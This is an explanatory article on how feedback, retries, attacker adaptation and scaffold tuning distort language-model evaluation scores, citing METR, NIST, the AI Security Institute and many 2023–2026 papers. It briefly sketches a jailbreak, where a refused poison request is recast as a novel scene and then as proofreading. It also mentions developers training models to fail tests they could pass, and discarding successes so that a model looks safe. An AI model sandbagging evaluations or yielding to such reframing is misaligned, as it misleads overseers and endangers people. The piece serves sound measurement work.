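# Keeping AI Evaluations from Coaching the Model They Test

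## How feedback during a test changes what the test measures

An evaluation of a language model is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Each task is called an *item*, and it can be an exam question, a programming problem, or a request that the model ought to refuse. Developers use the scores to compare models, buyers use them to choose one, and governments use them to judge how dangerous a model might be. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, and a safety evaluation measures how it behaves when somebody tries to use it to cause harm.

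In the simplest design, the model makes one *attempt* at each item, and no one receives any results until the test is over. The share of items the model solves this way is its *first-attempt score*. In many evaluations now, the testing software gives feedback during the test. It may report that an answer was wrong and invite another, add a *hint* about what was wrong, or display a running score. *Coaching* is a change in the model's behaviour caused by information the evaluation supplies during the test. The term does not imply cheating, and test designers often intend the help, but coaching becomes a problem when a reader mistakes a coached score for an uncoached one.

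### How a model improves without training

Training sets a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. A test doesn't change the weights, but it does change the *context*, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next piece of text. This includes the instructions, the test item, the model's earlier answers and anything the evaluator has added. The model computes how probable each continuation is given the whole context, so a different context can produce a different answer. *In-context learning* is a change in behaviour caused by the context while the weights stay the same. For example, a model shown three made-up nouns with their made-up plurals will usually form the plural of a fourth on the same pattern. The effect disappears in a *fresh context*, a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier attempts or items.

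Feedback can raise a model's test scores by a large amount. In *TextualRL*, Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the scores of a model's earlier attempts to revise only the text that guides it. This raised the test accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by an average of 24.4 percentage points across six benchmarks (reusable sets of items with a scoring rule).

Researchers disagree about what the model learns from such a history. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 play the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. GPT-4.1 also graded its own steps, and each new prompt included its earlier tries with their grades, labeled "Reward". The model solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 tries. With independent tries, it solved 49%, even when a puzzle counted as solved if any try was right. Performance dropped when the researchers removed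 the rewards, and they concluded that the model learns from rewards in context much as a program does in reinforcement learning, where numerical rewards drive the training.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) flipped, randomised or deleted the scores that models received for their earlier attempts. On two programming benchmarks and a simulated science laboratory, the models still improved over successive attempts by almost the same amount. When the researchers also held the earlier attempts constant, true scores improved results more than flipped and random scores did in only 14 of 360 pairings of model and task. In 213 pairings, the earlier attempts brought no improvement. Attempts with their lines scrambled helped about as much as intact ones, but attempts at a different task did not help. Showing a model its earlier programs raised the share of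 outputs that reproduced one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%, and the share was still about 27% when every program was marked a failure.

The experiment that held attempts constant better isolates the effect of the score itself, but it included no very large models, and attending to scores may help more in the Game of 24 than in programming. A test designer can restore the unaided condition by starting a fresh context, but not by deleting the word "wrong" while leaving the earlier answers in the conversation. Coaching can also lower a score, because a model tends to repeat what it has just seen, including failures.

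### Estimand, estimate and bias

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's mathematical ability with a person's height, which can be measured directly. An evaluator has to infer the model's ability from scores. Statisticians distinguish the *estimand*, the quantity the evaluator wants to know, from the *estimate*, the number the evaluation produces. *Bias* is the difference between the estimand and the average estimate the evaluator would get by repeating the whole evaluation many times. Adding test items reduces random error but does not change bias.

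*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the estimand from the rules for clinical trials and gives it four parts: a metric, the population it applies to, a way of acquiring the data, and a way of summarising them. "Chemistry ability" is therefore too vague to be an estimand, but the share of graduate-level chemistry questions that a model answers correctly at the first attempt, in a fresh context and without tools, comes close.

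A test score can be ambiguous even without feedback. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, points out that a single accuracy figure may describe performance on the test's own questions or on the wider set of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations of uncertainty. Feedback adds another choice, between performance with help and performance without it. A score that estimates one of these well can be a badly biased estimate of the other. If a model solves 80% of programming tasks after three rounds of error messages, that is good evidence about a programmer's assistant that always runs its code through a checker, but it overstates how well the model would do without one.

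*CreditAudit* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) writes the expected correctness of model *m* on question *x*, with reference answer *y*, as *c*<sub>m</sub>(*x*, *y*; π), where π is the protocol, meaning the conditions under which the model answers. A leaderboard score is measured at one value of π. The paper's experiments varied the instructions to the model, but π can also describe feedback. "Answer once" and "try again until right" are different values of π, so the scores under them estimate different quantities.

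### Who receives the information

Results can flow back to the model under test, an attacker, the rule that selects the items, or the evaluator tuning the set-up. The bias depends on which of these feedback loops is operating.

The most visible feedback loop is the one in which the model itself receives feedback during the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested models that could submit answers repeatedly. On one expert-level exam, resubmission raised scores by 9.3 points when the only reply was "Your answer has been saved", and by 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was correct (*correctness feedback*). *DrawingBench* (2025), a test of drawing by mouse commands, gives the model its score, a list of its errors and advice on how to improve before it draws again. Such feedback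 usually raises a capability estimate above the unaided level. On a safety test, a model that revises an answer after being told it was harmful will look safer than it is for users who receive the first answer. Feedback does not always raise scores, however. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026), GPT-4.1 improved on its second turn but then did worse in eight of ten subject areas on its third.

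In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Testers can learn from each response and improve their next attempt, even if the model sees every request in a fresh context. For example, a tester who asks how to make a poison and is refused might recast the request as a scene in a novel, get half an answer, and then ask for the rest as a proofreading job. A success on the thirtieth try proves that the weakness exists, but treating it as the chance that an ordinary harmful request gets through makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A test that allows only one clumsy try makes the model look safer than it is. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with its *attack budget*, which is the number of tries and the feedback the attacker had.

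When earlier results determine which item comes next, the score can change even if neither the model nor an attacker learns anything. Some school exams give a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Under this rule, a strong model and a weak one may both get about half their answers right, so scores that ignore difficulty will understate the strong model's ability and overstate the weak one's. In safety testing, a rule that keeps returning to topics where the model has failed will push the raw failure rate above the rate in ordinary use.

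The evaluator is the last recipient of feedback. A model that works as an agent runs inside a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code around it. Suppose the evaluator sees the model misreading the answer format, rewrites the prompt, runs the same items again and keeps whichever version scores higher. After twenty rounds, the prompt fits those items, including their quirks, and the score overstates how well the scaffold will do on new ones. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union on testing advanced AI, ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes in *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's best performance. Selection also affects published performance curves. In *SkillEvo* (2026), the curves for methods with access to evaluation results never fall, because they show the best version so far at every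 round. A method that edits without those results has nothing to select on, and its curve oscillates. Similarly, if a developer refines a safety instruction using the same requests that appear in the safety test, the measured failure rate will be misleadingly low.

### A model that knows nothing

A model that knows nothing about a subject and guesses at random has a 25% chance of being right on its first attempt at a question with four options and one correct answer. Suppose the evaluator answers each miss with "wrong, try again" and leaves the earlier answers in the context, so that the model can rule them out. The model needs a second guess only if the first fails, and it then chooses among three options, so the second attempt adds ¾ × ⅓, or 25 percentage points, to its chance of success. The third and fourth attempts add 25 points each, so the chance of success by attempt *k* is *k*/4,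 which reaches 100% at the fourth attempt.

*Resampling* gives the model the same number of attempts, but each is in a separate context with no information about earlier ones, so the model may repeat a wrong guess. The probability that all *k* attempts fail is (¾)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (¾)<sup>k</sup>.

For comparison, take a second model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions, gives them every time, and guesses on the rest.

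| Success by attempt | Knows nothing, resampling | Knows nothing, "wrong, try again" | Knows 60%, resampling | Knows 60%, "wrong, try again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 44% | 50% | 78% | 80% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 68% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

For a model that can only guess, the score rises from 25% to 68% only because it gets more tries. It learns nothing between attempts, but a question counts as solved if any of its four guesses is correct. The remaining 32 points, from 68% to 100%, come from the evaluator's feedback. Three verdicts of "wrong" carry log₂(4/3) + log₂(3/2) + log₂(2) = 2 bits of information, exactly enough to identify the correct option out of four.

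The gap between the two models' scores reflects what the informed model already knew before the test. The informed model leads by 45 points on the first attempt and by 19 after four resampled attempts. After four attempts with feedback, both models get full marks, so the test no longer separates them as intended.

The 32 points depend on memory as well as on the verdict. If the evaluator shows the model its earlier answers and asks for a different option each time, without giving a verdict, four attempts will also cover all four options, but the model won't know which was right. If the evaluator scores only the last answer, this model gets 25%, while a model that was told each verdict and stopped when it was right gets 100%. Resampling has the same weakness, because someone with the answer key must pick out the correct attempt. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*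 (2026), two small models answered each of 500 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 32 times. Counting a question as correct if any of the 32 answers was right gave one model 22.4 points more, and the other 10.8 more, than scoring its most frequent answer.

Real models depart from the calculations in both directions. A model that is confidently mistaken repeats the same wrong option when resampled, so it gains less from extra tries and more from the verdict than calculated. A model that has partial knowledge of the subject may work the problem through properly after being told "wrong", and the feedback then draws out knowledge that its careless first answer didn't show. A rising score alone doesn't show which of these effects caused it, and *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) warns that improvement over several turns does not by itself show that a model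 benefits from feedback.

### Why the shift is easy to miss

There are good reasons for each of these feedback loops. Programmers get error messages, and *DrawingBench* justifies its second turn on the grounds that agents in practice go through quick rounds of revision. An attacker who never adapts represents real attackers poorly, and a very easy item reveals little about a strong model. Leaving a confusing prompt in place leads evaluators to underestimate the model, so NAAIMES recommends revising prompts, provided that the items used for tuning are not also used for the final score.

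The rule for when to stop questioning a model can also reveal whether its answers are right, though it is easy to overlook as a form of feedback. Several papers had reported that models could correct their own reasoning when asked to review it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the right answers to decide when to stop asking. The model was therefore never asked to revise a correct answer, and a request for another review meant that its last answer was wrong. With that stopping rule, GPT-3.5's score on a test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7%; without it, one round of review lowered the score to 38.1%. The models are long out of date, but a stronger model does not remove the flaw, because it lay in the procedure.

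A reported score of 82% may come from first attempts, from a fourth attempt after verdicts on the first three, or from the best of twenty prompts, and the number alone doesn't show which. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, asks authors to state how they administered a test and what they intend the score to mean before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability. This is not yet routine. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat feedback and resubmission rules as part of the definition of the measurement, and report both.

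## Choosing which ability or risk the score should describe

An evaluator has to decide what the score is for before writing rules for feedback and retries, because the right rules depend on that purpose. NAAIMES makes this the first step in its guidance because the purpose shapes every later choice, including how to score the results. The same model and tasks can yield at least five defensible scores that support different claims.

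### Five quantities

The first-attempt score, which engineers call pass@1, describes what people get if they ask once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, treats it as a measure of reliability, since the user of a deployed system usually sees a single answer. The score reveals little about how many tasks the model could solve with more attempts. Suppose one model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 20% chance on every task. Both average 20% on the first attempt. With ten independent attempts per task, the first model still solves 20%, while the second solves an average of 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

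Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. *What Broke & Why* recommends estimating it by drawing *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, and counting the *c* correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64, because the model settles on one approach and stops trying less likely ones that occasionally work. The guide therefore recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and warns against switching between them without saying so.

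Resampling gives a pass@k score, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so someone with the answer key still has to pick out the correct attempt. The engineer Marc Brooker (2026) calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because enough tries can make almost any model look good. He accepts it mainly for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no human waiting for the answer. Where a failure would annoy or harm a customer, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests measuring the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row.

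Feedback on earlier attempts changes the probabilities of the answers a model may give next. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares scores with and without this feedback. Let *V*(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* passes and 0 if it fails. Both Pass@K and Seq@K average, over the tasks, the expected maximum of *V* across *K* attempts. Under Pass@K, the model draws every attempt from the same distribution, *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the task. Under Seq@K, it draws attempt *t* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *H*<sub>t−1</sub>), where *H*<sub>t−1</sub> contains its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. A Seq@K score has a definite meaning only if the evaluator specifies the kind of feedback, such as a pass-or-fail verdict, the output of failed tests or a written critique.

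An evaluator can also look for the highest level the model reaches with the best available prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would. The result is still only a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may later find a better technique.

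| Quantity | Claim it supports | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt, unaided | How often a person who asks once gets a correct answer | That a persistent user would also fail |
| Best of *k* attempts, no feedback | A correct answer is within reach for someone who can recognise it | That a user who cannot check answers will end up with it |
| Within *k* attempts, correctness feedback | What the model achieves when something reliably reports failure | What it achieves when nobody checks |
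| Within *k* attempts, expert hints | What the model and a helper with that knowledge achieve together | What the model knows by itself |
| Highest level with strong elicitation | The model can do at least this much | How it performs in ordinary use, or that it can do no more |

### Why some evaluators want feedback in the test

People seldom abandon a hard request after one bad answer. A programmer objects to part of an edit and asks for another, and a coding agent reads the output of the tests it runs. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) observes that most evaluations still specify the whole task in a single message, so they cannot show whether a model keeps up when the user's intentions change. Ordinary users' comments are specific enough to help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without feedback from real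 conversations and found that the feedback consistently improved them. Automated judges often missed the improvement, which may explain why such feedback had looked useless.

The best evidence for this side is a simulation by Yen and colleagues, in which a buyer compares four models on ten programming tasks, picks one, and then uses it on new tasks with feedback about failed tests. On HumanEval Pro, a set of Python problems, a buyer who chose by the best of five independent attempts got a model that solved an average of 70.8% of the new tasks within five attempts. Choosing by success within three attempts with feedback raised this to 96.8%. The models scored similarly without feedback, with 10.8 points between the best and the worst, but feedback widened the gap to 51.7 points. The experiment used only 40 tasks, though a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Across 26 pairings of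 model and benchmark, the gain from extra independent attempts had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the gain from feedback, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

The argument is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because underestimating the model can do much more harm than overestimating it. Someone determined to build a weapon will not give up when the first answer fails, so a test that scores only first answers would miss what they could eventually get from the model.

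### A score for the model and its tutor

Opponents reply that a score obtained with feedback measures the model and its tutor together. Their best evidence also comes from the experiments by Yen and colleagues. On 30 tasks in specialist domains, Claude Opus 4.7 solved none on the first attempt and half within five attempts. The tutor was the same model, which wrote critiques after reading the marking scheme. The researchers then pooled results from five models and measured the share of initially missed requirements that the models met in their best later attempt. This share was 36.5% with independent retries, 34.4% with only a verdict as feedback, 36.8% with critiques from a model without the marking scheme, and 73.8% with critiques from a model that had it.

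Access to the marking scheme therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement on these tasks, and the model could hardly have guessed some of the scheme's requirements. In one task, the model plays a strength coach for women, and a member of a men's netball team asks for a training plan. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly declined but failed because the scheme required it to cite the user's gender explicitly. If a critique includes this requirement, the model learns what the grader is looking for, so a higher score afterwards is poor evidence of expertise in strength training.

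An older experiment shows how easily the tutor's contribution can be mistaken for the model's. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave GPT-4 100 problems in which it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. It solved 16% in one attempt and nearly 40% when given up to fifteen further rounds with a perfect checker. There was no significant difference between listing every error and saying only that the answer was wrong. GPT-4 also reached 40% when it gave fifteen independent answers and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. When it checked its own answers, it got one problem right. Newer models make better use of being told that an answer is wrong. On the programming tasks of Yen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with bare failure messages than with independent attempts,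 though those experiments also used a reliable checker to determine when to stop.

Replacing a human tutor with an automatic checker removes accidental help from a model's score, but not deliberate help. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) raised the worry that people who prompt a model may give it unconscious cues, like those that let the horse Clever Hans seem to do arithmetic. An automatic checker gives no such cues. But GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of block-stacking puzzles with a checker telling it exactly what was wrong with its plans, so the score still includes the effect of that feedback.

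Feedback also makes published scores harder to compare. Yen and colleagues found that the best and worst models on a benchmark of complex instructions were 33.3 points apart when attempts were independent, but 6.7 points apart when the models received feedback on each requirement. A reader who compares one developer's assisted score with another's unassisted score could easily rank the two models in the wrong order. Even the smaller change of replacing the record of earlier attempts with a summary lowered success on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by 14.4 points.

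For autonomy, the research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained, and the human experts generally have the same instructions and means as the AI agents. The estimate suits a claim about working alone on a well-specified task, but it does not settle how a model would do in a job. METR (2026) asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works completely independently, and leaves the question open.

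### Who the helper is and what the helper knows

Much of this dispute disappears once each side specifies what it wants to measure. Yen and colleagues want to choose models for systems that will run with feedback, so they recommend testing with the feedback those systems will receive. Their opponents want to know what a model does unassisted. A buyer of a coding assistant needs the first measurement and a regulator worried about runaway agents needs the second, so neither result refutes the other.

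A single all-purpose score would still leave room for argument. Song and colleagues define capability as an average over the reasonable conditions in which people might use the model, but someone must decide which conditions are reasonable and how much weight each deserves. Making every test identical would not solve the problem either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. NAAIMES would always hold the scoring rules constant across models, but lets prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

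The remaining disagreement about the helper is factual. Researchers often use a second language model to play the user, and *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes how they brief it. In one travel-planning test, the simulated traveller knew that two people were going, that they liked Mexican and Indian food, and that they had $6,300 to spend. Real travellers know these things, so it is fair to let the simulated one reveal them gradually. Simulated users also commonly receive a reference answer, which real users don't have, and feedback that draws on it inflates the score. Real users wrote in shorter fragments than simulated ones and changed direction without warning, which may make them worse at coaching the model.

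The same distinction applies to programming. A developer can show the model the output of whatever tests the project has. In Yen and colleagues' coding experiments, the detailed feedback came from the same tests that decided the grade, and the researchers acknowledge that the score measures success with that feedback. Showing the model one set of tests and grading it on another would be closer to how developers work in practice.

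In misuse testing, the person helping the model is the attacker, and official guidance increasingly asks evaluators to describe this person. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends that when the concern is an inexperienced attacker, prompts should reflect that inexperience, perhaps by being copied from recorded sessions with inexperienced people. The same institute's elicitation protocol adds that attackers differ in their ability to judge the model's output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a danger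 threshold defined by whether a model can help "an amateur" build a bioweapon. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' practices lists pass@5 among the results reported for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Pass@5 reflects what a user could achieve only if the user can tell which of five answers is right, so by itself it does not describe an amateur.

### One model, two decisions

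A hypothetical model solves 20% of a set of hazardous tasks on the first attempt and 55% within ten attempts when the evaluator tells it after each failure that its answer was wrong. The developer must decide whether to release the model to the public and whether to let it work unsupervised as an agent on the company's own network.

For the release decision, the 20% figure is the better guide to the risk from a novice without an answer key, because a novice who asks ten times has ten answers and no way to choose among them. The relative difference between the two rates grows when a project has several steps. If three such tasks must all succeed and their outcomes are independent, the chance of success is 0.8% at the first-attempt rate and 17% at the assisted rate. Even 20% may be too high, since the evaluator probably wrote better prompts than a novice would. But it may be too low for tasks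 where a novice can tell whether an attempt worked, such as writing malicious software, since anyone can see whether it runs. A novice can eventually tell that a laboratory procedure has failed too, but if each failure uses up a month and a batch of materials, ten attempts are unrealistic, and the developer should measure success within two or three.

The 55% figure is closer to what an expert who can check results would achieve with the model, because the expert's own judgement replaces the evaluator's verdict. Even this could be an underestimate, since an expert can also explain what was wrong, and measuring that effect would require a test with expert hints. But the expert could have solved some of the tasks without the model. The AI Security Institute measures the added danger with human uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with an AI system and with existing tools such as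 internet search. If the developer's threshold for release refers to amateurs, 55% overstates the relevant risk, except on tasks where an amateur can easily see whether an answer works. Relying on the 20% figure would be reckless if the threshold covers trained chemists.

The decision about the unsupervised agent should start from the 20% figure, provided the agent had its normal tools during the test, because nobody will be there to tell it when it is wrong. But the agent can still learn whether an attempt worked from its surroundings, such as when a server grants or refuses access. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, its success rate may approach 55%, but if the first failure sets off an alarm, it gets only one try. The developer should rerun the test without the evaluator's verdicts but keep the error messages and refusals that the agent would meet on the real network.

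## Tuning prompts and tools without tuning to the test

Tuning a scaffold on the tasks that produce the final score inflates that score, but an evaluator who does no tuning may miss an ability that never appears with a poor scaffold. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on questions that require facts from more than one article. One question required knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold restated the question for its second search, and in 128 runs it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. A revised scaffold searched for the name found in the first search. It found the article in 125 of 128 runs, and the model answered correctly in 122.

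That change would help with many questions. Adding "the dates in the sales file are day-first" to the prompt helps with only one task, but it also raises the score. To tell general improvements from specific ones, evaluators divide the tasks into a *development set*, which they may study and tune against, and a *test set*, which they keep back for the final measurement.

### METR's sorting of failures

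In March 2024, METR published guidelines that turned this division into a written procedure. METR wanted to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work by someone else, such as a thief who fine-tunes stolen weights or the many users of a public model. Active tuning also makes it harder for a developer to pass the evaluation by training a model to fail the specific tasks while keeping the underlying ability.

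The evaluator begins with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and supplies the best scaffold available. They then run the development set and sort the causes of failure:

- A *spurious* failure is easy to fix and reveals nothing about ability, and the same fix works on nearly all other tasks. Examples are a bug that truncates the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of budget left.
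- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more work would help. The model may misunderstand a technical concept or lose track of something it read earlier.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for the task at hand that may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry could spoil tasks that need care.

The evaluator fixes every spurious failure and makes a good-faith attempt to fix the others. They stop once they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or the five most important if new types keep appearing.

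On the test set, the evaluator may still repair spurious failures. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the problem and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. They may not repair real failures, and they may repair a tradeoff only if they decided during development to repair that type wherever it appeared.

METR's companion protocol gives a reason to allow some repairs during a final test. Its standard for adequate tuning is that another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Another team would fix a crash at once, so leaving it in would understate the risk. The same fix would work on almost any task, so it also gives the model no information about the one being tested. Repairing a real failure would usually mean giving the model task-specific help, which is the coaching that the test set exists to prevent.

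Telling legitimate fixes from tuning to the test takes judgement. METR treats a browsing tool's failure to display one web page as underperformance by the agent, even though it looks like a bug, because extra code for that page would be fitted to the task. For failures of disposition, such as giving up early, METR asks whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction.

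Rerunning failed runs can inflate the score, because it gives the model another chance to be lucky. If a model succeeds at random on half its runs, and the evaluator wrongly labels every failure spurious and reruns it once, the score rises from 50% to 75% with no improvement in the scaffold. Continuing a run from the point of failure avoids much of this inflation. Reporting the score before and after repairs shows readers how much it depends on the evaluator's labels.

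METR also lists red flags to check for afterwards. A development score well above the test score suggests overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR recommends trying a less closely fitted agent to see whether the tuning is lowering the test score. Scattered results on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, may be due to ambiguous instructions, crashes or lucky guesses. If selective reruns or exclusions lower the total, METR treats this as evidence of gaming, because a developer who wants a model to look safe has a motive to discard its successes. A company advertising its model has the opposite motive, so in its reports the warning sign is reruns that raised the total. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts and check that each remaining failure has a written explanation and is of a type the rules allow to remain.

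When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *Resources* page adds that the procedure is labour-intensive and can overestimate a model if evaluators label real failures spurious, or underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

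METR's more recent practice relies less on tuning. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements with two general scaffolds that it has not optimised for any model family. To check that these don't hold models back, METR compared them with the specialised scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (repeated re-draws of the results that show how much chance matters). With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Where the specialised scaffolds did much worse, METR read the transcripts and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs, which counts as repairing spurious failures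 in the 2024 sense. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but the comparison is easy to repeat, and METR expects to do so periodically.

### Dividing the tasks

The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol is a checklist for experiments on tuning. Under scientific rigour, it lists an appropriate baseline, a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. The baseline shows how much of the final score came from tuning, and the pilot exposes broken tools before they affect the main result. Researchers must also deal with *distribution shift*, where the development tasks differ in kind from the test tasks, and avoid *data leakage*, where information about the test tasks reaches the people or programs doing the tuning. They report negative results as well as positive ones. The institute says this is to prevent duplicated effort, but it also lets readers see how many versions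 somebody tried before one worked. Writing prompts and building scaffolds are harder to standardise, and the institute treats parts of this work as evolving norms.

NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five items for manual exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the remaining data for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators log every change, the reason for it and its effect. On a small benchmark, these percentages leave few tasks for the final evaluation. If 25 of 100 tasks remain, a score near 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, too large to detect most improvements. *Evaluation Cards*, a 2026 proposal for reporting evaluations, also covers how the evaluator separated the sets and why that separation suits the purpose, so that readers can check the division.

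Randomly dividing tasks into development and test sets is not always enough. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general the claim about an agent, the more the test tasks should differ from the development tasks. Unseen examples are enough for a claim about one fixed kind of problem. An agent that books flights should also be tested under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website. A claim about web browsing in general requires unseen kinds of task, and a claim about general ability requires unseen domains. Only five of the 17 agent benchmarks they examined had a suitable holdout set, even counting stated plans to create one. Seven had neither a holdout set nor any sign of a plan for one.

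Their main example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of popular websites. STeP scored 35.8%, more than double the best baseline agent in the original WebArena paper. It contained hand-written procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To reach a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for instance, it added "/user/" and the username to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this suited STeP's developers, who had set out to handle a fixed list of known tasks. The score was misleading only to people who took it as a measure of how well an agent would handle the web.

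### How much of the gain survives

Evaluators can now automate their tuning. In what researchers call harness evolution, a second model reads the failures, rewrites the scaffold (also called a harness) and reruns the tasks. Experiments with this method provide the best measurements of how much gains shrink on new tasks.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. When they tuned and scored on the same tasks, the average first-attempt score of three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then tuned on 45 tasks, used 10 to choose the best version, and tested it on the other 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after tuning. With 34 tasks run twice, one extra success moves a model's score by about 1.5 points, so this test could easily have missed a true gain of two points.

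Larger initial gains make the shrinkage easier to see. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied three tuning programs to 11 models on four benchmarks. Excluding ALFWorld, a simulated household, the gain was smaller on unseen tasks than on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 cases. It was less than half as large in eight, and in four the tuned scaffold did worse than the original. Using a separate validation set to choose among versions raised the test score in ten of 16 comparisons and lowered it in six.

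The gain also shrinks as new tasks become less like the ones used for tuning. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a program tuned a scaffold on three system-optimisation tasks and raised their average score by 0.12. The gain was 0.06 on other tasks of the same family and 0.03 when a different model used the scaffold, with no clear gain on unrelated families. More tuning does not necessarily help. *EMHO* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, reports several runs in which later rounds maintained or raised the development score while the score on unseen tasks levelled off or fell.

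Restricting the tuning may preserve more of the gain. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, rejected any change that named a particular task or depended on words found only in particular tasks. They accepted a rule only if the agent could tell when to apply it on a task it had never seen. This raised GPT-5.4's first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, from 54% to 66% in five rounds, and they report that the improvement carried over to held-out tasks and other models. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each tuning batch, so that a change has to work for all of them. A human evaluator could adopt either rule.

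Even a gain that survives may not mean that the model can do anything new. On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, Kim and colleagues found that tuning the scaffold raised the first-attempt score by 25.14 points. Of these, 21.02 came from tasks that the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with the original scaffold. On three datasets not used in the tuning, the tuned scaffold raised first-attempt scores slightly on two, but it solved fewer tasks than the original within 64 attempts on all three. An evaluator measuring the upper limit of a dangerous capability should therefore run the final test with both scaffolds.

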